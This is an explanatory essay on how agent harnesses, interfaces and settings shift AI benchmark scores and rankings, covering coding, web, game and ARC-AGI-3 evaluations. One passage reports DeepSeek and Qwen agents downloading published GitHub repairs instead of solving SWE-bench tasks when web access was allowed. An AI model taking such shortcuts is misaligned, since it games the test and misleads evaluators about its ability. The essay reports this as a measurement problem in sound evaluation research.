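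In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from screenshots, completed 61.4 per cent of the tasks in a revised version of *OSWorld*. Yang and colleagues' 2024 claim that language models could not yet see well enough to operate graphical programs directly is therefore out of date. An agent that fails in ordinary desktop software may still have misread the screen, but a tester can no longer assume that this is the main reason.

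### Listing the moves or writing a program

A 2025 dispute concerned the form in which models had to answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong.

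The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also reasoned for less time, although they had room to continue. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple group concluded that the models had a basic limit in carrying out exact reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author and which he later said had begun as a joke. He argued that the long lists ran into the limit on how much a model can write, and that some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason. He also pointed out that the models had scored zero on larger versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, even though those versions have no solution. In preliminary tests, several models were highly accurate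 when he asked them for a program that would print the moves for fifteen disks.

The objection about the river puzzle is correct, but the one about length is only partly right. If a move takes about ten tokens, the fifteen-disk solution needs about 330,000, far more than the 64,000 the models could use. The ten-disk solution needs only about 10,000, and the models were already failing there. Their reasoning also used some of the tokens, but the limit doesn't explain that failure.

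Compounding errors might reduce the score to zero even without a sudden loss of reasoning. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right has a 36 per cent chance of listing 1,023 moves without a mistake, and practically no chance of listing 32,767. Compounding errors can't be the whole explanation, because one model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in the river puzzle.

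Asking for a program also changes what the test measures. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model can reproduce it from memory. A correct program shows that the model can state the method, but the Apple group wanted to know whether it could follow one. Listing a thousand moves is an extra demand if the test is meant to measure planning. But if the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure exactly, listing the moves is the skill being tested, and writing a program lets the model skip it.

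Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations by having models produce the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time. The models still struggled at around eight disks, which supports the Apple group. But they solved very large versions of the river puzzle once the researchers left out the impossible ones, which supports Lawsen.

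Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a more extensive harness in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the method and the current position, and asked for one move at a time. The software discarded malformed replies and sampled each move repeatedly until one answer was clearly ahead. The system solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers supplied the method and the harness kept track of the disks, so the result isn't evidence that the model could plan the solution. It does show that a model can get a long list of moves wrong even though it can make each move reliably when a harness checks its replies.

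## How far the harness moves agent scores and rankings

Harnesses differ in much more than their reply formats. Researchers can measure the combined effect of these differences by running the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses. Some have found score gaps of 30 points or more, while others have found gaps no larger than those between two runs in the same harness.

### Large gaps within one model

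GAIA tests general-purpose AI assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three harnesses on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

One harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another gave the same model three roles: a planner that divides the task, an actor that carries out the parts, and a rater that reviews progress. The last had the model write a complete plan without using tools, then carry it out.

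On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude attempts that crashed because of a software fault affecting only Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as wrong answers halves the gap from 28 points to 14. About 18 per cent of Opus's attempts in the better harness ended in an error, and excluding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. They might have succeeded less often, because the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages and so may have been more common on questions that needed a lot of searching.

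ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gap isn't due to the planning and rating alone. The two planning harnesses had the same tools, which makes comparisons between them cleaner. The written plan worked very well for one model and badly for another. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86 per cent with the written plan and 75 per cent with the three roles. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23 per cent with the written plan, about 23 points below its score with its best harness.

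Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With crashed attempts excluded, the score gaps between harnesses on the easier questions fit that prediction, at 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the harness. Starace had planned to use the models' reasoning mode but switched it off to save money. The gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, because it may provide some of the same benefit as a harness that makes the model write a plan.

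*Harness-Bench* gives mixed evidence on the same prediction. Across ten models and seven harnesses, stronger models' scores varied less between harnesses when the score was the share of tasks earning at least 80% of the credit (a correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is practically no relationship with so few models.

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which provided most of the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed. Zhang and colleagues report that on the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the tasks in the SWE-agent harness and 34 per cent in the leaderboard's own general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 per cent, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. The standard error of Sonnet's gap is roughly 9 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be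 due to chance.

Most of these comparisons are between a harness made for the benchmark and one that wasn't. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed 18 models on the leaderboard, explain that the general-purpose harness makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. They say that many of their results depend on using this harness as the baseline, and that many of the other harnesses would have looked far better against one with no tools. The gaps are good evidence that an ill-suited harness can lower a score severely, but they don't show how much scores differ between two well-made harnesses.

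### Small gaps between coding agents

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three open-source coding harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Two models attempted 50 tasks once in each harness. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench Pro, which tests command-line work such as building software and recovering data. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 per cent of the tasks in Goose and 50 per cent in each of the other harnesses. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 per cent in Goose and 46 per cent in each of the others.

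The 95 per cent interval for MiniMax's 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18, so the study can't rule out a large effect. A separate breakdown of outcomes in the paper lists slightly fewer successes, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

Vats and Golev's most striking result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But their figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens a turn with the Qwen model, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness normally sends the model its instructions and the record so far at every turn, and 750 tokens would hardly be enough for that. Goose's count may have left out text sent in earlier turns. Vats and Golev accept that differences in how the harnesses count tokens may contribute to the gap, but they consider the ratio robust.

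In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether its own harnesses understated models' abilities. It reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which several copies of the model propose each action and other copies rate them.

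When METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more than ReAct, but its horizon barely changed.

Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check on the agent as it works, but METR's tasks have no such person. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered further help to a user who didn't exist. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how the products compare in ordinary use. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with whichever of these two METR harnesses seemed to work better for that model.

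### Running the same harness again

Vats and Golev ran each combination once, so they couldn't tell how much the scores would vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation by rerunning models in unchanged harnesses. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 445 of the other tasks.

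On the hard tasks, two runs of the same model in the same harness typically had different outcomes on 13 per cent of the tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13 per cent of outcomes, while changing the model changed 26 per cent. This comparison is poor at detecting small effects, because a harness that lowers a model's score by two or three points hardly adds to the number of changed outcomes. Liu and Han therefore also estimated how large the score differences could be. On the larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction for eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model.

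A single run can misleadingly suggest that the harness affects scores. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, its scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han calculate that a test with 445 tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, while a test with 45 tasks would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 13 points. Most of the small differences they saw on the hard tasks are therefore uninformative when each model is considered separately.

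*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* compared three models on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each model once in each of four harnesses. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in two of the harnesses and 0.400 in another, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or by two tasks, so some of the difference between harnesses may be chance variation.

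That one rerun suggests that a single run typically misses its long-run average by about 0.09. If all four harnesses were equally good, each model would still have a best and a worst harness by chance, and the largest of the three gaps would average about 0.26, practically the same as the reported gap. One rerun is a poor basis for estimating noise, so this shows only that chance could have produced such a gap.

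The ReAct harness was the worst for all three models, which is some evidence of a real effect. If the harnesses were equally good, the same one would be worst for all three models only about one time in 16. The researchers say that the noise is about as large as the effect, and they present the numbers as estimates, not as a hypothesis test. They also report that the ranking of the models depends on the harness, but this finding needs the same caution because a change in one or two tasks was enough to reorder the models.

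Liu and Han did find some harness effects that were too large or too consistent to dismiss. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. It solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both OpenCode runs, and 21 and 20 in the mini-SWE-agent runs, a difference of 14 points with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 23.

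### Do the rankings change?

The table shows what percentage of the larger set each of Liu and Han's four models solved in its first run. The Claude Opus 5.5 figures cover only the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
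| **Qwen3.6-35B-A3B** | 69.7 | 71.5 | 66.6 |

The models rank in the same order in all three harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B's score drops a lot in OpenCode, but the gaps between models are large enough that it keeps its rank.

Models of similar strength change places more easily. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 of the hard tasks in its two runs, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21 and 20. In OpenCode, HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24, while DeepSeek solved 27 in both runs. Seeing the reversal in both runs makes it more convincing, though it is one of the most striking among 21 possible pairs of models. Claude Opus 5.5 led by a wide margin in every harness.

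Other studies differ on whether changing the harness changes how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research tasks, using Claude Code for all of them, then each developer's own harness, then OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in all three setups. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview outperformed a MiniMax model on a set of program repairs in Codex, but the MiniMax model did better in OpenCode. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that both the ranking of models and the best harness for each model depended on the tasks. It compared 66 combinations but counted only one run per task, so some of these changes are probably noise.

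Hardy and colleagues tried to put a number on how well harnesses agree. They imagine drawing two harnesses at random, running the same models on the same tasks in both, and correlating the models' scores. In terms of the variance components explained earlier, the expected correlation over n tasks is

agreement = [V(model) + V(model × task)/n] / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × harness) + V(rest)/n]

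The numerator contains the differences between models that both harnesses would show, and the denominator adds those that appear in only one of them. With 20 tasks and the invented variances used earlier (60, 40, 20 and 80, in the order of the formula), agreement is 62/86, or 0.72.

Across nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, estimated agreement between harnesses ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. At 0.151, a model's score in one harness hardly helps to predict its score in another. But the estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals don't overlap, so the data support a difference between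 the two benchmarks, but not the claim that browsing harnesses scramble rankings completely.

Agreement can also be low simply because the models are nearly equal in ability. V(model) is then small, and even slight differences in how well each model works with a given harness will reorder them. Hardy and colleagues therefore want testers to re-estimate reliability whenever the set of models changes.

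Their other results show that a leaderboard can look very dependable when it ranks fixed combinations of model and harness, yet be less reliable as a ranking of the models themselves. Rankings of the combinations had reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of the models had reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

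A harness may also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score much. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a Qwen model in its developer's harness and in Inspect, a general evaluation framework, with three attempts at each of 570 cases. A case counted as solved if at least two attempts succeeded. The model solved 75 cases only in its developer's harness and 59 only in Inspect, so the outcome differed on 134 cases while the total score differed by less than 3 percentage points.

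Some of that disagreement must be chance. Liu and Han compared two runs of the same tasks. Where two harnesses disagreed on a task in both runs, the same harness solved the task both times in five cases, and the harnesses swapped results in seven. But Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 per cent probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. Their finding may differ because the harnesses in their data vary much more than Liu and Han's three coding agents do.

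### Why the results conflict

Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of program repairs, in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. METR, however, found no advantage for Claude Code with the same model. The first comparison comes from a public leaderboard rather than a controlled test, so settings other than the harness may also have differed. Even careful studies can disagree if their harnesses, tasks or limits differ.

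Some score gaps reflect how well a harness is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. A tester who saw only the first score might have blamed the harness's design instead of the incomplete connection.

A model can score much higher with one harness than with another when its context is limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One version sent the model the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a 20,480-token context limit, the model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. With a much larger context, it scored about the same with both.

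However, an agent can run out of context without failing many more tasks. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its record, and in one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of the 45 hard tasks overflowed the context. The model also failed most of these 11 tasks in the other harnesses, so it would probably have failed them anyway.

A limit on the length of each reply may explain Qwen3.8-27B's loss in OpenCode. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts on the larger set, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits the explanation, but the increase isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076).

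Longer and harder tasks give a harness more chances to affect scores, since they involve more steps, more text to remember and more errors to correct. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lead in OpenCode was 14 points on the hard tasks but less than 2 on the others. In Starace's study, Opus's gap between harnesses was 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones, but Haiku's gap was about the same on both.

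Training can make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained further on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains from developing Claude and Claude Code together. In Liu and Han's results, any such gain was small for Claude Opus 5.5. Its lead in Claude Code was about 2 points on the larger set, and it had no lead on the hard tasks. METR tested GPT-5 in Codex but not GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI had trained for that harness, and accepts that this model might have done better there.

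### A better interface or extra help?

Besides providing an interface, a harness may plan the work, check the answer, or make several attempts and pick one. A tester can separate these functions from the interface by asking what would still help a model that never misreads a screen or writes a malformed command. A clearer error message about a missing bracket would not help that model, but a second attempt at a difficult bug might.

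Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks at each attempt, and its failures are independent. A harness that makes three attempts and can recognise a correct result will score

1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent

The 38-point gain depends on the harness identifying correct results. If it picks at random, the score stays at 40 per cent. The model reads the task and writes its commands exactly as before, so calling the gain an interface effect would wrongly imply that awkward controls had been hiding half of the model's ability.

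Some harnesses do part of the work that the test is meant to measure. Finding the relevant code is part of repairing a program. Zhang and colleagues report that a helper that does this search added about 2 points to several models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents on 12 aspects of their design, describes a similar difference between agents that have to find the files and agents whose user chooses them. When the user chooses the files, the score isn't evidence that the model can find them.

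Internet access can help agents even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agents' access to everything except the model.

They also came close to isolating the interface's effect by removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its shell, and by trying a release from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score stayed within one task of its usual total. With 45 tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the result fits the evidence that special editing commands, which GPT-4 Turbo needed in 2024, matter much less to the strongest current models.

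Experiments often change both kinds of feature at once. Lewis's better version shortened old tool results, which changes what the model sees, but it also interrupted unproductive work, which is closer to supervision. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to run the harness with each feature switched on alone. Starace's planner, actor and rater would also need to be tested separately, and all versions should have the same token budget so that the extra roles don't just add more attempts.

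Removing a harness's help can create a new interface problem. The harness in *The Double Measurement Confound* originally fetched every page of data, retried after errors and removed duplicates, so all the models tied. When the researchers had the models do these tasks themselves and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models.

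Those zeros don't show that the weaker models couldn't do the work. Llama 3.3 70B collected about 83 per cent of the records when the harness wrote the final file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself. In another task, copying out the 750 records would have taken about 40,000 tokens, but the researchers allowed no more than 12,000. They left that task out of the main results because it measured how much a model could write rather than how well it handled the data.

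### One harness, the best one or several

Testers can respond to all this in several ways, and each supports a different claim.

| What the tester does | What the result can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs every model in one common harness** | Model A does better than model B in this harness | The harness may suit one model |
| **Runs each model in its best harness** | Model A can do better than model B when both have a harness that suits them | One model's developer may have searched harder |
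| **Averages over several harnesses** | Model A tends to do better across harnesses like these | Two or three harnesses are a small sample |
| **Discloses the harness** | This combination of model and harness got this score | Two disclosed scores may still not be comparable |

Running every model in the same harness is the cheapest way to compare them, and Liu and Han's larger test suggests that it works well enough when the models' scores are far apart and the harness is well made. It works less well when the scores are close. A tester can check a close ranking by running those models in a second harness and rerunning each of them in the first.

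Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing a model in its deployment harness to predict how it will perform in ordinary use, and taking its best score across several harnesses to estimate the most it can do. The second approach suits a tester who wants to know whether a model could ever carry out a dangerous task, since failure in one harness is weak evidence that it couldn't. But the best score also reflects any help the harness gives. To measure what the model can do alone, the tester has to use only harnesses that leave the relevant work to the model.

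Reporting only a model's best score across several harnesses also inflates that score. If a model is equally good in seven harnesses and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its best score will be about 2 points too high on average. A rival tested in only one harness gets no such boost. Choosing the harness on some of the tasks and reporting the score on the rest avoids this bias. *Harness-Bench* did this for ten models, keeping similar tasks on the same side of the split. In all 20 repetitions, choosing a harness for each model earned full credit on more tasks than using the same harness for every model, so lucky scores don't fully explain the advantage.

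Averaging over several harnesses suits a claim about models in general, but it multiplies the cost. Hardy and colleagues suggest saving money on tasks. They estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that a smaller, balanced selection of tasks would be about as reliable as the leaderboard's full set and would cost about $19,000 instead of more than $47,000. Both approaches help only with claims about agentic work in general. A company that wants to know which model is best at browsing the web still has to test browsing, preferably in more than two harnesses.

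## Games played by AI models and the controls they are given

A harness can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to the skill claimed. A program that reads the positions of units directly from a strategy game doesn't have to find them on a screen. If it can also issue thirty precise commands in a second, it may beat a better strategist who acts more slowly. Both advantages are sources of construct-irrelevant easiness if the developer presents the win as evidence of superior strategy.

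### StarCraft with the whole map in view

In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies and fight in real time. A person sees only part of the map in detail and has to move a camera to look elsewhere, so watching a battle means neglecting the base. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind, won all ten of its games against the professionals TLO and MaNa. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the versions that played these games could see the whole map at once, as if fully zoomed out, except for units the game hides from a player, so they didn't have to choose where to look.

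In January 2019 MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar whose view was restricted like a person's. The result is weak evidence about how much the wider view had helped, because it came from a single game against a new agent, not one of the earlier winners with its view narrowed. The new agent's estimated rating was still very high, and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar.

DeepMind also pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals. In a passage quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, it conceded that the program's actions might be more precise. An average can also hide short bursts, since a program that makes 200 actions a minute for 19 minutes and 1,800 in the decisive twentieth still averages 280.

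By October 2019 DeepMind had changed both controls. The new AlphaStar had to move a camera, and its peak action rates were well below those of people. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the game was designed around human limits, so removing those limits changes the game. This version reached the top league, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. That is much better evidence of strategic skill than the first ten wins, although a cap on the number of actions doesn't limit how accurate each one is.

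*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge et al., 2019) sets out six criteria for a fair contest between a person and a program. No contest could meet all six unless the program were practically a person, because both sides would have to receive the same input, be able to make the same moves, have trained for equally long, know the same facts about the game, have equal computing power and share the same general knowledge.

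DeepMind's changes addressed the first two criteria, but AlphaStar had still played far more games than anyone could in a lifetime. This doesn't matter if the claim is only that it plays well, but it would matter a great deal for a claim that it learns as quickly as people do.

### Pokémon with and without a map

Language models began playing Pokémon games publicly in 2025. The player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and fights battles. Nothing happens until the player acts, so reacting quickly gives no advantage. But a model that can't read the screen or remember where it has been may wander for hours.

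Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the harness in which its models played Pokémon Blue. The harness gave the model some information from the game's memory, partly overlaid on a screenshot, and automatically mapped every explored tile with a count of visits. The model could also call on a pathfinder and a tool for boulder-pushing puzzles, both separate copies of Gemini with specialised prompts.

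Each aid affects a different claim about Gemini's abilities. The readings from the game's memory reduced its need to interpret the picture, and the automatic map reduced how much it had to remember. Gemini worked out the pathfinder's routes itself, but a person had decided that finding a route should be a separate job. A completed game is therefore evidence of what Gemini can do with these aids. When the developer put different Gemini models in the same harness, their progress differed greatly. This is good evidence that those models differ in that harness, but it can't show how a rival model would have done with aids designed for it.

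*Orak* (2025) tested twelve models on Pokémon Red in the same setup, with three trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9. The other eight scored zero, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. The models received the game state as text. Adding a picture raised GPT-4o's score only to 41.7, well within the variation between trials, and left Gemini's unchanged. The text evidently contained most of what these models could use, so the scores don't show how well they would have played from the screen.

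By 2026 some models could finish a Pokémon game from images, evidently without needing readings from the game's memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed in a vision-only harness, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat it from screenshots. These results don't show which model plays better, because the harnesses were built separately. Guides to Pokémon have also been on the web for decades, so a model may have learned the route in training.

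### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 uses new games to avoid that problem. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) released the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo action and cell selection. Nothing moves between turns, apart from short animations after an action. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the taker the rules, the goal or what the keys do.

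A test taker might press a key and see a small block move, so she tries the other keys to learn how to steer it. When the block crosses a coloured cell, a shape on the far side of the grid rotates. She has to work out whether the shape matters and what counts as winning. The easy first level introduces the game, and later levels combine its rules.

Teaching the controls first makes sense in Physics Playground, a drawing game that assesses physics. In ARC-AGI-3, it would remove part of the target skill, because the score is supposed to show how efficiently a player discovers an unfamiliar game's rules and acts on them. ARC-AGI-3 also requires skills outside that target, such as reading the grid, writing down a click's coordinates and keeping a record of what has happened.

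ARC Prize keeps most of the games secret. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. For each level that an agent completes, the score is

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, with the sixth worth six times as much as the first, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

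Similar scores can have different causes. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes the first four at the baseline pace and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48 per cent. An agent that completes all six but takes 1.4 times the baseline number of actions scores 51 per cent.

Squaring also magnifies the effect of memory failures. Suppose a person finishes a level in 20 actions, and a model would have done the same but forgets a rule and needs 20 more actions to rediscover it. Its score falls from 100 to 25. Only actions in the game count, not thinking, so a program that can simulate the game can rehearse a thousand moves without lowering its score.

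### What the human baseline means

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They received no game-specific instructions and had about 20 minutes per game. ARC Prize included a game only if at least two people completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore refers to people collectively and doesn't mean that an average person solves them all.

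ARC Prize sets the baseline for each level at the middle action count among people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts if their number was even, so people who got stuck don't affect it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but the estimate is plausible given how the baseline is defined. A model that scores 50 per cent therefore isn't necessarily half as good as an average person.

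### What the two harnesses keep

ARC Prize originally tested every model without tools, using the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The best score at launch was 0.50 per cent. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games, and OpenAI investigated why a model that could finish Pokémon did so badly.

OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 grids. In a long game, the model could lose an early observation it still needed.

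OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. The model kept its private reasoning between actions, and compaction replaced a long record with a summary instead of cutting off the start of the record. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The published scores don't include either setting on its own, so they don't show how much each contributed.

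In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is a minimal interface used for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve the games, but the model must decide what to write in its visible notes, since only those carry its thinking forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations. ARC Prize's policy is to enable no tools, such as running code, unless it says otherwise. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

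| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Max** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **Extra high** | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **Medium** | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| **Low** | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 come from different reasoning settings. The gap is 36 points when both scores are measured at max and 45 when both are measured at high.

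With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than at the low reasoning setting. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, Astra may have reasoned privately and lost that work. ARC Prize didn't test this explanation. Its policy is to report a single run, so some of the difference may be chance.

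The best run with the adapter scored higher than the best Standard run and cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. The adapter run cost roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Three readings of the same scores

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, should manage with the Standard harness. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

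Because both models used the same interface, their scores support the claim that Astra outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol in that harness, by 62.7 per cent to 7.8 per cent. Close comparisons are less reliable, because the interface disadvantages a model that plans in private more than one that writes its plans in its replies. ARC Prize can reasonably define good note-taking as part of general intelligence, but its human testers didn't have to write anything down to remember their own thoughts. Astra's 62.7 per cent is therefore not an equal comparison with people in discovering rules, since Astra had a handicap that they didn't.

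François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but thought it fair to use general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

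OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always reflects the settings as well as the model, and that testers should use the settings of its products. This is right for a customer who will use those settings. The adapter result is also evidence that the model can discover the games' rules, because it completed nearly all the games efficiently with a harness that added no rules or strategies for them.

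OpenAI's argument doesn't show how its models rank against those of other companies. The Decoder's headline compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two models hadn't been run on the same games with equivalent settings. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's own settings, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a result from the official test.

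TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly objected that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Buntz (2026) had reported both of Astra's scores on launch day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

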